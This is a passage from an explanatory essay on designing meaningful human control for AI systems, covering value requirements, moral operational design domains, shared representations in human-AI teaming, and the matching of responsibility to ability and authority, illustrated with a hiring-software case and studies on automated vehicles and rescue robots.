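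Written reasons make the discussion easier. Under IEEE 7000, a standard for building values into systems, teams keep a Value Register. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM* (2022) describes how a numbered chain in the register connects each core value to the system requirements below it. A new manager who wants to cut the recruiter's five minutes could learn from the register why they are there, but not whether five is the right number.

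Outsiders can also review the draft. In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), outside stakeholders present the values they have sorted, developers present their first requirements, and the group adds to or changes the requirements. Applicants at such a meeting would soon notice that none of the six requirements lets them see their scores. But the employer chooses whom to invite and pays for the changes. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect those of marginalised ones. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) still lists weighting a community's values fairly as one of the method's difficulties.

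### When a requirement is met and the norm fails

According to *Assessing the sustainability of egg production systems in The Netherlands*, the European Union banned conventional cages from 2012 and allowed only enriched cages, with at least 750 cm² per hen, or alternatives such as barns. The new minimum is two-thirds more than the old one of 450 cm², so a cage that just met the old requirement would give hens too little room by the new standard.

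The same can happen with the hiring system. The recruiter may get her five minutes per application and spend them approving whatever the software suggests. One attempt to tighten the connection between values and requirements uses "counts-as" rules, which state that one thing counts as another in a given context. For instance, a signature may count as accepting responsibility for a pass mark. A computer can then check continually whether a system fulfils its requirements. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022), which builds on this approach, acknowledges that focusing on measurable requirements limits the approach to technical compliance. The signature rule, for example, can't ensure that the signer has thought about the mark. Any checklist carries the danger that teams will follow only its letter.

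Van de Poel admits that there are no good methods yet for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. He recommends monitoring systems in use and revising them, because technologies have unexpected effects and values themselves change. Revision can be slow. The cage ban took effect thirteen years after the 1999 directive behind it. The employer could move faster by deciding in advance what would trigger a review. For example, if the recruiter reverses nothing in three months, the employer should find out whether the model is excellent or she has stopped checking its output.

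### Five minutes or four hours

Requirement 5 also conflicts with the reason the employer bought the system. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 applications would take 83 hours and 20 minutes, but the recruiter has four hours. Van de Poel describes four strategies for handling such conflicts between values.

The employer could optimise by putting saved wages and wrong rejections on one scale, which would require someone to price a wrong rejection. It could set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets both minimums. It could look for a new design that avoids the conflict, perhaps a short work sample that a person can judge in a minute. Or it could specify the value differently, for example by having the recruiter review only the 150 applicants nearest the pass mark and 50 others picked at random, which would take 16 hours and 40 minutes.

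Under the last option, the other 800 results rest on the score alone. Nobody has a real chance to prevent the rejections among them, so the design no longer meets the tracing norm as written. The employer has to either pay for more time or weaken the norm and defend the weaker version, and the hierarchy makes that choice harder to hide.

Conflicts between people can be easier to settle than conflicts between values, because people can agree on a requirement for different reasons. A job applicant may want a written reason for a rejection out of self-respect, and the employer may want one in case of a lawsuit. Van de Poel, borrowing from John Rawls, calls this an overlapping consensus. Cila, Lupetti and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dramatic Things*, however, that designers learn more about users and their homes by acknowledging value conflicts than by eliminating them. They worked with professional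 actors to explore life with smart products that impose their own values.

### Do designers use it well?

No recent study appears to show designers deriving requirements with a values hierarchy, although older ones may exist. Van de Poel sees few good examples of projects that applied design for values to several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated.

The closest recent studies look at related activities. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), 18 interaction designers each picked one value from a list and designed for it in a single session. The researchers state that this was not value sensitive design, since nobody repeatedly consulted the people affected or mapped tensions between values. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), 12 design professionals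 worked on a brief using a map of value tensions and cards describing values and harms, then discussed the work in interviews.

Interviews like these can show how designers think about values, but not whether two teams with the same brief would arrive at similar requirements. A small study could test this by giving ten teams the hiring case and the same two norms, then counting how many write a requirement about the recruiter's time.

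## The moral operational design domain

Even a complete set of requirements for the hiring system would leave open which jobs and applicants the employer should use it for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address this with their first property, the moral operational design domain. They adapted it from automated driving, where engineers have to state in advance where a car can drive itself.

### Where a car can drive itself

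An operational design domain is the conditions under which a system's makers intend it to work. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) quotes the standard definition, written by the engineering association SAE International. The definition covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For example, the domain of a motorway driving feature might be dry, divided roads in daylight at up to 110 km/h.

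Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for safety engineers from the University of York, attributes the limits to two causes. The car may not perceive its surroundings well enough, as when bright sunlight hits the cameras at an angle, or it may not act reliably, as when ice lengthens its stopping distance. The maker has to show that the car drives safely within the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The car can do so by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition", for instance by stopping at the roadside. If nobody in the car can drive, only the second option is available.

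Several groups have published lists of what a domain should include. One from the University of Waterloo covers five areas (road structure, road users, animals, other obstacles and environmental conditions) in enough detail to classify cloud cover. Hawkins warns that no list is guaranteed to be complete and that a very detailed domain becomes too large to work with. He suggests starting with a coarse description and adding detail to an element only where it turns out to affect the vehicle.

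On 24 June 2026 a UN body adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must monitor how the vehicles perform after deployment (UN News, 2026). The draft also required them to describe the operational design domain's geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users (Sidley, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). These are all physical or traffic conditions, and a car could meet them all in a place where most people would not want it to drive.

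### From "can" to "ought"

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain the difference with a hammer. A person can use it to injure somebody, but ought to use it only for nails. Common sense is enough to recognize misuse, and the user is responsible for it, though not for an injury caused by the head coming loose. With an AI system, people often cannot tell so easily where acceptable use ends or who is responsible, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to write down the limits of acceptable use.

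A system should therefore operate only where it both can and ought to. Suppose a self-driving taxi handles a narrow street beside a primary school well. Its operational design domain includes the street, but the moral domain might exclude it between 8:30 and 9:00, when parents would rather have no through traffic. Conversely, people may think a car ought to serve villages where the road markings are too worn for its cameras. Including those villages in the moral domain doesn't permit the car to drive there, but it gives the maker a reason to improve the cameras.

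Some technical lists, such as one by the safety researchers Koopman and Fratrik that Hawkins describes, already include traffic laws and social norms among the things a car will encounter. In such a list, a norm is a condition the car has to handle, like rain, but in a moral domain it can also be a reason to keep the car away.

### Writing the domain down

The first requirement is that the domain be explicit. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would begin by modelling the environment, listing the kinds of things in it and how they relate. For a car, the material elements include roads, obstacles and weather, and the relational elements are the ways the car interacts with its driver and with pedestrians. For the hiring system, the material elements would include the vacancy, the recording and the applicant's microphone. The relational elements would include what the recruiter can see and change,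 and how an applicant can contest a result. The team has to ask how each element affects the system's behaviour.

The team then adds the moral reasons, which it can collect from earlier cases, the literature, interviews and workshops. In the car example, these reasons include avoiding accidents, reducing travel time and giving older people more independence. In the hiring example, the employer may want to reduce discrimination or attract more applicants, while applicants may want to decide how they present themselves.

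A reason such as "independence for older people" doesn't specify any road or passenger, so somebody has to turn it into a statement about situations, and at this step the reasons conflict. The car in the example needs a driver who supervises it constantly and can take over. A woman with failing eyesight has the strongest claim to the independence the car offers, but safety counts against letting her use it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognise such tensions and ask for an inclusive specification and careful communication of the domain, but this doesn't settle whether she may use the car.

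A short moral domain for the hiring system could look like this. The details are invented.

| Part | What the employer writes | How the firm would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | First-round screening for call-centre jobs, with answers in English | The job code on the vacancy and the language of the recording |
| Excluded uses | Decisions on promotion or dismissal. Scoring anyone with a condition that affects speech or facial expression; a recruiter interviews them instead | The job code for the first. For the second, only if the applicant mentions the condition |
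| Conditions for stopping | Scoring stops and recruiters take over if the pass rates of men and women differ by more than five percentage points, or if the average score moves by more than a tenth in a month | Monthly statistics |
| Disputed case | An applicant offers written answers because she does not want software to analyse her face. Nobody scores or rejects her until the hiring manager and a staff representative have decided | Somebody has to read her request |

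In the last row, two of the moral reasons conflict. The employer wants to treat every applicant the same way, partly to reduce discrimination, and the applicant wants to choose how she presents herself. The row specifies who decides and what happens to her application in the meantime, though it doesn't resolve the conflict. Without that row, the software would probably decide by default, since an application with no video would have no score and would not reach the next round.

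### Keeping the system inside

The second requirement is that something must confine the system to its domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues borrow techniques for this from aircraft and cars, and the technique that works depends on the kind of element.

Geofencing suits material elements. A geofenced drone compares its position with a map and does not cross a set boundary. The hiring software could similarly reject any vacancy whose job code is not on the list. Risk-based route planning is a less strict version, in which a drone flying over a town takes the path that endangers the fewest people. Both methods need data that a sensor or database can supply, such as a position, a population map or a job code.

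For relational elements, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest envelope protection. In an aircraft, the flight computer blocks any command from the pilot that would take the plane outside its operating limits. A hiring system could similarly prevent the recruiter from confirming 200 names with one click. The technique limits what the person and the machine can do to each other, but it can't make the recruiter read the files.

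Moral elements are the hardest to enforce. One option is a probabilistic guarantee on outcomes, which promises with a stated confidence that the system's results stay within a limit. The limit of five percentage points in the table is a natural candidate. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and the system passes 110 of the men and 90 of the women. Their pass rates are 22% and 18%, so the gap is four points and the system appears to be within the limit. But the standard error of that gap is

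√(0.22 × 0.78 / 500 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 500) ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5 points. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is then 4 + 1.645 × 2.5, or about 8 points. The employer can't guarantee a limit of five on this evidence. If the same pass rates held, it would need more than 8,600 applicants of each sex to do so, and few employers have that many for one kind of job.

Any such guarantee also depends on future applicants resembling past ones, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues caution that these approaches might not hold in real applications. Even a sound guarantee would cover only requirements expressed as rates. It could limit the gap between men and women, but it has no bearing on whether an employer should score faces at all.

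A fallback state limits the damage once the system has left its domain or is about to. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention drivers who speed up when a car assists with the steering. The car could then fall back to a safer mode, or draw the driver's attention back to supervising. A fallback can apply to any kind of element, provided that something detects the problem and the fallback is available. If the hiring software stops scoring halfway through a round of 1,000 applications, the rest go to a recruiter who has four hours to review them. An employer that has not budgeted for her extra time will be tempted to switch the scoring back on.

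### A value-aligned domain for vehicles

The most detailed attempt to specify such a domain is for traffic. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) proposes Value-Aligned Operational Design Domains, which have two parts. The first is a ranking of goals, which may be incomplete, that determines which goals the vehicle may sacrifice for others. The second is a set of conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, each with a required level of confidence. The exit conditions also name who takes over, such as the driver or a remote operator.

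Rakow and colleagues represent a value as a goal that the vehicle pursues. They use a model from game theory that describes each agent by its goals, its beliefs and the actions open to it. An agent faces a conflict when, given its beliefs, no option clearly serves its goals better than the others. Because often nobody is there to insist on moral and social values, Rakow and colleagues add an imaginary second agent whose goals are the vehicle's moral and social obligations. A value conflict then becomes a conflict between the two agents, though the vehicle can always disregard the imaginary one.

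The model can therefore show that a vehicle has overridden a value, but not how often it may do so before people should call it misaligned. Rakow and colleagues raise this question but leave it open. As an approximation, they suggest patterns, such as environmental concerns taking priority over efficiency for more than half of the distance travelled. This can be measured, but a car could satisfy it on a 100-kilometre trip just by saving fuel for the first 51 kilometres and ignoring emissions after that.

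To find conflicts before deployment, developers start with cautious assumptions about what people value and build a simplified model of how the vehicle interacts with them. They then search the model for situations in which goals clash, show these to the people concerned, and revise. This could work better than a workshop that starts without examples, because a cyclist may find it easier to react to an animation of a car passing her than to list her values.

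In the worked example, a vehicle drives on a motorway. It may trade off lower emissions, shorter travel time and smooth traffic flow, none of which ranks above the others. To enter the domain, the vehicle must not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. To stay in the domain, it must not plan to leave within 30 seconds. The driver has accepted up to 20% more travel time, so a one-hour trip may take 72 minutes. If the vehicle predicts with 85% confidence that the trip will take longer than that, it asks the driver what to do. If it predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

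These conditions are precise enough to program, apart from "normal traffic", which Rakow and colleagues still plan to define formally. But the example is less convincing as a moral boundary. The only exit condition that depends on a value protects the driver's time. Smooth traffic flow matters mostly to other people on the road, but no amount of obstruction would trigger a handover for their sake. Because the three goals are unranked, a tester could object to a choice inside the domain only if it was worse on one goal than another available option and no better on the other two.

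The researchers deliberately leave the goals unranked. In AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), they explain that arriving on time may matter more than saving fuel on the way to an important meeting, but less on a leisure trip. That seems reasonable, though the vehicle then needs information about the purpose of the trip.

Rakow and colleagues describe an architecture in which the vehicle estimates the last moment at which an answer from the driver would still be useful and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none comes. They report no implementation or experiment, and they list decisions under time pressure as an unsolved problem. Their proposal shows that engineers can write a value-aligned domain in a form close to a specification, but nobody has yet shown that a vehicle can follow one.

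### Domains for other AI systems

A car's operational design domain can be described by roads and weather, but these categories don't suit a hiring system or a chatbot. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes five categories for AI systems in general: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can arise (such as data or interfaces), protected characteristics like age and disability, and the organisation's assets. An assessor records the hazards that arise from combinations of these categories and ranks each by probability multiplied by severity.

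Khlaaf's main argument is that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model without specifying a domain, because it has too many possible applications. Aviation authorities approve particular aircraft designs under set requirements and have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle. Likewise, a company that wants to use a general model to screen job applicants would assess it for hiring, even if it had already been assessed for customer service. This is a good reason to write down domains even for systems that seem able to do almost anything.

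The category of people is especially useful for human control. Khlaaf draws from earlier work a list of roles for a "human in the loop", including correcting errors, bearing accountability, adding friction and being a "warm body". The recruiter with four hours is nominally there to correct errors. If the employer had to name her role in the domain, it would have to either give her the time to do that or admit that she is there for another purpose.

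Khlaaf would probably object to treating a moral domain as a safety measure. She argues that AI researchers confuse safety with a system doing what its makers intended, and that a system can cause harm by fulfilling that intent. An employer could write its good intentions into a domain and keep the system inside it, and the system could still reject people who would have done the job well. Khlaaf allows a domain to include value-related properties, but she wants a separate analysis of who could be harmed. The two approaches are compatible, and the hiring domain above would be better if someone had started by considering the rejected applicants.

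Her ranking needs the probability of each hazard, but she leaves how to determine it outside the paper's scope. She notes that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

### Noticing that the domain has changed

A boundary is testable only if the system, or somebody watching it, can detect when it has been crossed. For a machine that must stay between two temperatures, a thermometer is enough. Ryan and McDermid argue that learned components are different because people describe the domain in terms such as fog, night or cyclists, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers, and the conditions under which it performs well may not match the description. They show a picture of street art that an image-recognition model labelled as a bus. Almost any domain that a person wrote for a city car would include streets with murals.

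Ryan and McDermid also cite a fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona. A test vehicle failed to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle, kept changing its classification of her, lost the information about her path, and did not warn its distracted safety driver. They think that making the written domain more detailed would solve only part of the problem and could give engineers false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find where it actually works, then build detectors for the gaps, though they are unsure how feasible this is. Each retraining could also change the model's real domain, so the probing would have to start again.

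The table for the hiring system has the same weakness. Its monthly statistics would catch a sudden jump in scores, for instance after a software update, but not a change in what the scores mean. If the call centre switched from taking orders to handling complaints, the recordings and scores could look the same as before but predict performance less well. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point to methods for detecting this kind of change, known as concept drift, in which the relation between the inputs and the predicted outcome shifts over time. Here the outcome is an annual performance evaluation, which the employer first gets up to a year after hiring someone and never gets for the people it rejected.

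Moral boundaries are even harder to monitor. In another example from Rakow and colleagues, a car overtakes cyclists closely but legally, and they feel intimidated. The car cannot detect their discomfort, so it does not represent its conflict with them. Designers could add sensors for signs of discomfort, give travel time less weight near cyclists, or rule out close overtaking. The last option is the easiest to test because it requires measuring distance rather than discomfort. But distance is only a proxy for discomfort. Rakow and colleagues note that cyclists may also mind noise and splashing water, which a car could still cause while always keeping 1.5 metres away.

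Most of a moral domain will probably have to rely on proxies like this, so the team also needs to hear from the people affected. Rakow and colleagues suggest letting people report behaviour they dislike and comparing the reports with the vehicle's logs. This comparison helps only if the logs include what bothered them.

### Who judges the exceptions

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues admit that the boundaries of a moral domain "will remain blurred", because people can't quantify everything that matters morally and they disagree about it. They conclude that people, not the AI, should decide if and when the system may leave its domain. In their view, checking whether a system is inside its domain takes deliberation in context rather than a yes-or-no test. People may also conclude that nobody should use AI in a given setting.

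This answer is hard to reconcile with the techniques they recommend. Envelope protection works because the pilot can't override it, but a moral domain needs someone who can override its limits. If the recruiter may set aside the rule against scoring people with a speech condition whenever she sees a good reason, she will find reasons to do so when she is busy. If she may not, the rule will sometimes produce a result that everyone involved thinks is wrong, such as making an applicant with a slight stammer wait two weeks for an interview when they would prefer a score.

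One solution is for the employer to block a few uses outright, such as dismissals, and let a named person decide on the rest and record her reasons. An auditor could then test the blocked uses in the ordinary way. For the others, the auditor could check whether a person decided, how long it took and what reasons she gave, but would have to rely on their own judgement about whether the decision was right.

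People can also judge only the exceptions that reach them. A hiring manager will hear from an applicant who asks to send written answers, but not from one who says nothing and gets a low score because of how she speaks. Rakow and colleagues would have the vehicle keep a database of conflicts that were new or that it could not resolve, so that rule-makers can revise the rules. An employer could likewise record applicants' requests. If forty people a month ask not to have their faces analysed, the hiring manager should probably change the domain instead of deciding case by case.

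## Shared representations between people and AI systems

The recruiter who reviews the list and the hiring manager who rules on exceptions both need a fairly accurate idea of what the software does. The software's design also rests on assumptions about them, for instance that somebody reads the files before confirming. The second property that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, compatible representations, covers both this understanding and these assumptions. The representations also include who does what and what the work should achieve.

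A person's representation of something is a mental model of how it behaves. She uses this model to explain what it has done, predict what it will do next and decide what to do herself. A software system's representation consists of the data and learned patterns that determine the system's behaviour, including any assumptions its designers built in.

### Compatible without being identical

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use a driving example to show how incompatible representations become dangerous. A driver thinks her car is steering, while the car's software has her registered as in control, so nobody is steering. This can happen even when the driver is competent and the sensors work.

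The driver's and the car's representations must be compatible, but they needn't be identical. The driver needn't know how the car detects lane markings, and the car needn't represent why she is travelling. Both representations must, however, agree on who is steering now, and the expectations they contain must be compatible. If the car sounds an alarm five seconds before it gives up control, she must expect to have only a few seconds. Compatible representations can also both be wrong, for example if both contain a speed limit of 100 km/h after roadworks have lowered it to 70. The property therefore also requires the representations to be appropriate.

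The mismatch is already built into the group's imaginary car. The car can usually complete a whole trip without help, and the manufacturer advertises its autonomous features, so drivers may conclude that it doesn't need them. But it does need an alert driver, and it doesn't monitor whether the driver is alert.

The representations should also include the reasons in the moral domain, and both people and the AI system have to update them when those reasons change. Designers must decide how detailed the representations should be. A car could represent only a pedestrian's position and path, or also her height, age and intentions. With the extra detail, it could slow down for a child, but it would also be guessing personal facts about someone who never agreed to interact with it.

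### Co-active design

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend co-active design for working out which representations a system needs. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed it in *Coactive Design* for robots that work as teammates, rather than as remote-controlled tools or on their own. It starts from interdependence, the ways a person and a machine depend on each other.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) formally defines a simple kind of interdependence. Two actions by different agents are interdependent if the effects of the earlier one are among the preconditions of the later one, or add(earlier) ⊆ pre(later). For example, the recruiter can't confirm a list until the hiring software has compiled it. By this definition, she and the software are interdependent even if she confirms the list without reading it, so the definition identifies which one depends on the other, but not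 whether they understand each other.

Co-active design has three steps, which a team repeats. The team first identifies the dependencies in each part of the task. A dependency is required if one side can't do the work alone, and opportunistic if it could but would do better with help. For each dependency, the team specifies what has to be observable, predictable and directable. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) explains that all three apply to both sides. Each side can observe the relevant state of the other and of the task, predict the other's actions well enough to rely on them, and influence what the other does.

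| | What the recruiter needs | What the software must register or do |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | Which parts of the recording lowered the score | Whether she opened the file or only clicked "confirm" |
| Predictable | Which kinds of applicant it tends to score wrongly | How many files she can review before the deadline |
| Directable | A way to reverse the result or leave a trait out of the score | A way to hold the list back until she has seen the doubtful files |

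In the second step, the team chooses which dependencies to support and builds the interface and functions for them. It then evaluates what changed, using feedback from people and performance analysis.

*Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies the analysis to a humanoid robot that approaches a task and opens a door. The researchers charted what the operator and the robot need from each other and coloured each element. Green elements generally work, yellow ones sometimes fail, orange ones fail badly enough to affect whatever depends on them, and red ones are missing or never work. An engineer can see from the chart what to fix next, which makes it more practical than most frameworks for human control.

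According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), a team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used co-active design to build its operator interface for the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, and a later analysis credits the method for the team's success. This shows that engineers can use the method on a real machine, but it is weak evidence that the method caused the success, because the method came from the same institute and a competition can't separate the method's effect from the quality of the robot or the operators.

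It is still unclear how much observability, predictability and directability different tasks require, which *AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) listed as an open question. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* also criticizes the approach for neglecting robustness and security. This matters for the last row of the table, because an outsider could misuse a function that lets the recruiter change results.

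### How a machine models a person

The simplest way for a machine to learn what people intend is for them to tell it. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, describes a simulated rescue in which participants pressed buttons to tell the robot which room they would search, and the robot then searched a different one. This method works only if people remember to press the buttons.

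A machine can also infer intentions from behaviour, or probe for them. Before changing lanes, for instance, a car could drift slightly and check whether the driver reacts. Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and tries to infer what a person values. It takes her past choices and searches for a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, under which those choices would have been the best available. Suppose the hiring software uses the formula

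reward = a × (evidence of teamwork) − b × (length of the answer)

and looks for the values of a and b that best explain the recruiter's past decisions. With 72 seconds per applicant, she often turns down people who give long answers, because she never reaches the relevant part. The method assumes that she chose rationally and without that time limit, so it produces a high b, as if she disliked long answers. The software would then rank these applicants low even in a week when she had time to listen.

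Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accept that the method probably can't recover people's preferences by itself, because human planning departs systematically from the rationality the method assumes. They still think the method can help keep representations aligned. They recommend checking a system's assumptions about people, building tested models of human behaviour into its planning, or combining learned patterns with explicit rules. A model that included the recruiter's time limit would do better. But even a perfect model of her choices would reproduce any prejudice in them, and the tracking condition concerns reasons, which her choices may not reflect.

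### Three meanings of "teamwork"

The hiring software scores personal traits such as teamwork, which the recruiter, the applicant and the model may each represent differently. Suppose the recruiter takes teamwork to mean covering for colleagues when calls pile up. An applicant thinks it means getting on with people, so she talks about the football club she runs. The model gives higher scores to applicants who smile and say "we" more, because employees with good evaluations did more of both in the training recordings. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that the meanings of such soft skills are fluid and contestable, and they want applicants, employers and the AI to be aligned on what competence means for the job.

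Ordinary use may never reveal the mismatch, since people who cover for colleagues often say "we" too. A test has to separate the behavior from the wording, as a photograph of a husky in the snow would have separated wolves from snow for the wolf classifier. The employer could record 40 pairs of answers. In 20 pairs, only one answer describes covering for a colleague, and the smiles and pronouns are the same. In the other 20, the content is the same, but only one speaker smiles and says "we". If the scores barely differ within the first 20 pairs but differ widely within the other 20, the model is not scoring what the recruiter means by teamwork.

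Before she sees any scores, the recruiter should also predict which answer in each pair will score higher. If she can do this, she knows that the model rewards smiling and can allow for it, so her picture and the model's are compatible even though they differ. Guessing would get about 20 pairs right, so she would need at least 26, which guessing would reach only about 4% of the time.

Applicants could take the same test, since they choose what to say based on what they think counts. But an applicant who learns that smiling raises her score can smile more, so teaching applicants how the model works would make its scores even less informative. The employer has to change the model or stop using the trait.

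### Experiments with explanations

People form mental models of a machine from its interface, its explanations and their own training. Verhagen distinguishes transparency, which means disclosing information, from explainability, which means clarifying it. For example, a transparent rescue robot reports that it is moving to a certain room, and an explainable one adds that this is the closest unsearched room.

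In an online experiment by Verhagen, 72 people each worked with a simulated robot to find eight victims and bring them to a drop zone in the right order. One group's robot was silent except when it needed help, another group's was transparent and a third group's was explainable. The fourth group had an adaptive robot that gave most explanations only once and sent fewer messages when time was short. Everyone did two versions of the task. In one, the person and the robot had four victims each and hardly needed each other. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls. Verhagen paused each task twice to ask eight questions about the robot, such as which areas it had searched, and calculated the average shares of correct answers.

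| Robot | Little dependence | Heavy dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

All three communicating robots beat the silent one when dependence was low. When dependence was high, only the explainable robot beat it by a statistically significant margin. The robot's style had no detectable effect on workload or on the team's performance. Explanations also did not detectably increase people's trust, or how well they felt they understood the robot, compared with transparency. Each group had only 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

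Nearly all the questions had five options, so guessing would have scored about 20%. The silent group scored 18%, which suggests that people learned almost nothing about a robot they didn't need. The two columns are harder to compare because three of the eight questions differed between versions. Under heavy dependence, two questions asked what the robot couldn't carry or identify, which even the silent robot revealed by asking for help. Verhagen suggests that people also pay more attention to a robot they depend on. The different questions and the extra attention probably both affected the scores.

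A second experiment, with 80 people, tested whether trust follows a robot's reliability. The robot gave three weather forecasts and got the second wrong. It predicted light rain and advised people to carry on, and anyone who did lost ten points in a downpour. After each forecast, the robot told participants whether it had been right, and they rated their trust in it. The ratings correlated more strongly with the robot's accuracy so far when people had to act jointly with the robot (0.69) or could choose to (0.60) than when the two worked separately (0.40 and 0.42).

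Verhagen takes this as first evidence that joint action helps people calibrate their trust. But the ratings measure how people reacted to an error they already knew about, not whether they could have anticipated it. The groups did not differ detectably in how well they followed good advice and ignored bad advice. The reported rates imply that only about a quarter of participants ignored the false forecast, which is understandable because the only earlier forecast had been correct.

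The dissertation's last experiment used a physical robot in a mock firefighting search. A system called TEAMS suggested three destinations, explained them with a chart, and drove the robot to the one the operator chose. Four people tried both TEAMS and steering by joystick, and 26 others watched recordings of the two interfaces. Verhagen had predicted that the viewers would rate TEAMS better on workload, trust, situation awareness and usability, and would prefer it overall. None of these predictions held, and all the ratings except trust significantly favoured the joystick.

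The four operators, in contrast, liked TEAMS. They had a median of 0.5 crashes with it and 3 with the joystick, though they explored only 37.5% of the rooms with TEAMS, compared with 87.5% with the joystick. Most thought TEAMS took more practice, and two barely used the explanatory chart. The operators' comments are more informative about the system than the viewers' scores, because viewers could only estimate how much an operator would understand. With four operators, though, this is a pilot study.

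### Measuring understanding

Verhagen offers two ways to find out whether someone can predict a robot. Researchers can ask how far she agrees with the statement "I feel like I can predict the system's next action", or ask her which room the robot will search next. Only the second question has a right answer. The framework sets aside users who wrongly believe that they understand the system. This is a serious omission for research on control, because these users include overconfident drivers. Researchers could ask both questions and look for people who feel sure but answer wrongly.

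The first rescue experiment suggests a gap between how well people understand a robot and how well they think they do. In the version with heavy dependence, people with the transparent robot knew hardly more about it than people with the silent one (59% versus 56%), but they reported much better understanding. However, participants answered the questionnaire only once, after both versions, and the transparent group had known far more in the other version, which may have raised their ratings.

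The questions Verhagen asked during the pauses, known as situation-awareness probes, measure knowledge, but many were about facts that the talkative robots had just announced, so people could often answer by remembering the messages. Only one of the eight was about what the robot would do next. It appeared only in the version with little dependence, and its result was averaged with the others. Predictions about cases a person hasn't seen, like the 40 pairs of answers, come closest to testing a mental model.

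None of these measures covers the machine's representation of the person, so none measures compatibility itself. For the car, researchers could pause a simulator at random moments, ask the driver whether she or the car is steering, and compare her answer with the car's log. This would let them count mismatches without asking drivers how well they felt they understood the car.

Results from different laboratories are difficult to combine. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025) report in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* that researchers have used most test environments only once or twice and have not agreed on what a good study requires. Even with a common test, the acceptable score would depend on the task. An accuracy of 99% would be very good for a recruiter predicting the software's results, but very dangerous for a driver judging whether they or the car is steering.

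## Matching responsibility to ability and authority

Besides understanding the software, the recruiter needs the time and permission to correct it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues address this need in the third property they propose, using a rule borrowed from research on automated cars.

### The rule

*Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2012) defines four terms for people and machines that share a task. Ability is the means or skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out, including resources such as time, tools and staff. Authority is what someone is allowed to do, which the system's designer usually decides in advance. Responsibility is a duty assigned beforehand, for which the person is held to account afterwards. Control means actually influencing events. Ability and authority make control possible but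 don't guarantee it, since a driver who can brake and is allowed to may still not do so.

The rule connects three of these terms:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

Nobody should have permission to control more than they are able to, or be held responsible for more than they have permission to control. Flemisch and colleagues give the example of a parent and a young child crossing a busy road. The child is worse at judging traffic, so the parent decides when to cross and bears all the responsibility if something goes wrong.

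When authority exceeds ability, a person may make decisions she can't make well. A recruiter who may overturn any result after a quick look will sometimes replace a correct result with a wrong one. Flemisch and colleagues knowingly accepted this kind of mismatch in their prototype cars. When an emergency left the driver too little time to react, the car took over, but the driver could still override it because the law at the time required that.

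When responsibility exceeds authority, a person answers for things she had no permission to change. The recruiter in the original hiring system, for instance, can't reinstate any of the 800 rejected applicants. If the employer holds her responsible for wrongful rejections, this is unfair to her and doesn't protect the applicants, because she couldn't have changed the result however careful she was.

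Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues state the rule correctly when they introduce it, but their practical advice says that "authority should not be smaller than ability", which reverses the first inequality. This is probably a slip, since the rest of their discussion follows the original order. Flemisch and colleagues do mention a tendency in the reversed direction, in that people who think highly of their abilities want matching authority. But a team that followed the reversed version could go badly wrong, because it requires authority to be at least as great as both ability and responsibility without linking those two. An employer could then give the recruiter full authority and all the blame, but only four hours, without breaking the rule.

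Even in its correct form, the rule only sets an upper limit on responsibility. The employer could satisfy it by making the software's results final and the recruiter responsible for nothing, which would leave a responsibility gap. Flemisch and colleagues therefore add that whoever has more control should carry more responsibility, and that when a machine has the control, the people behind it should carry that responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are stricter. They hold that only humans can be responsible, so all of the software's abilities and authority must lead back to some person's responsibility.

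### What four hours can support

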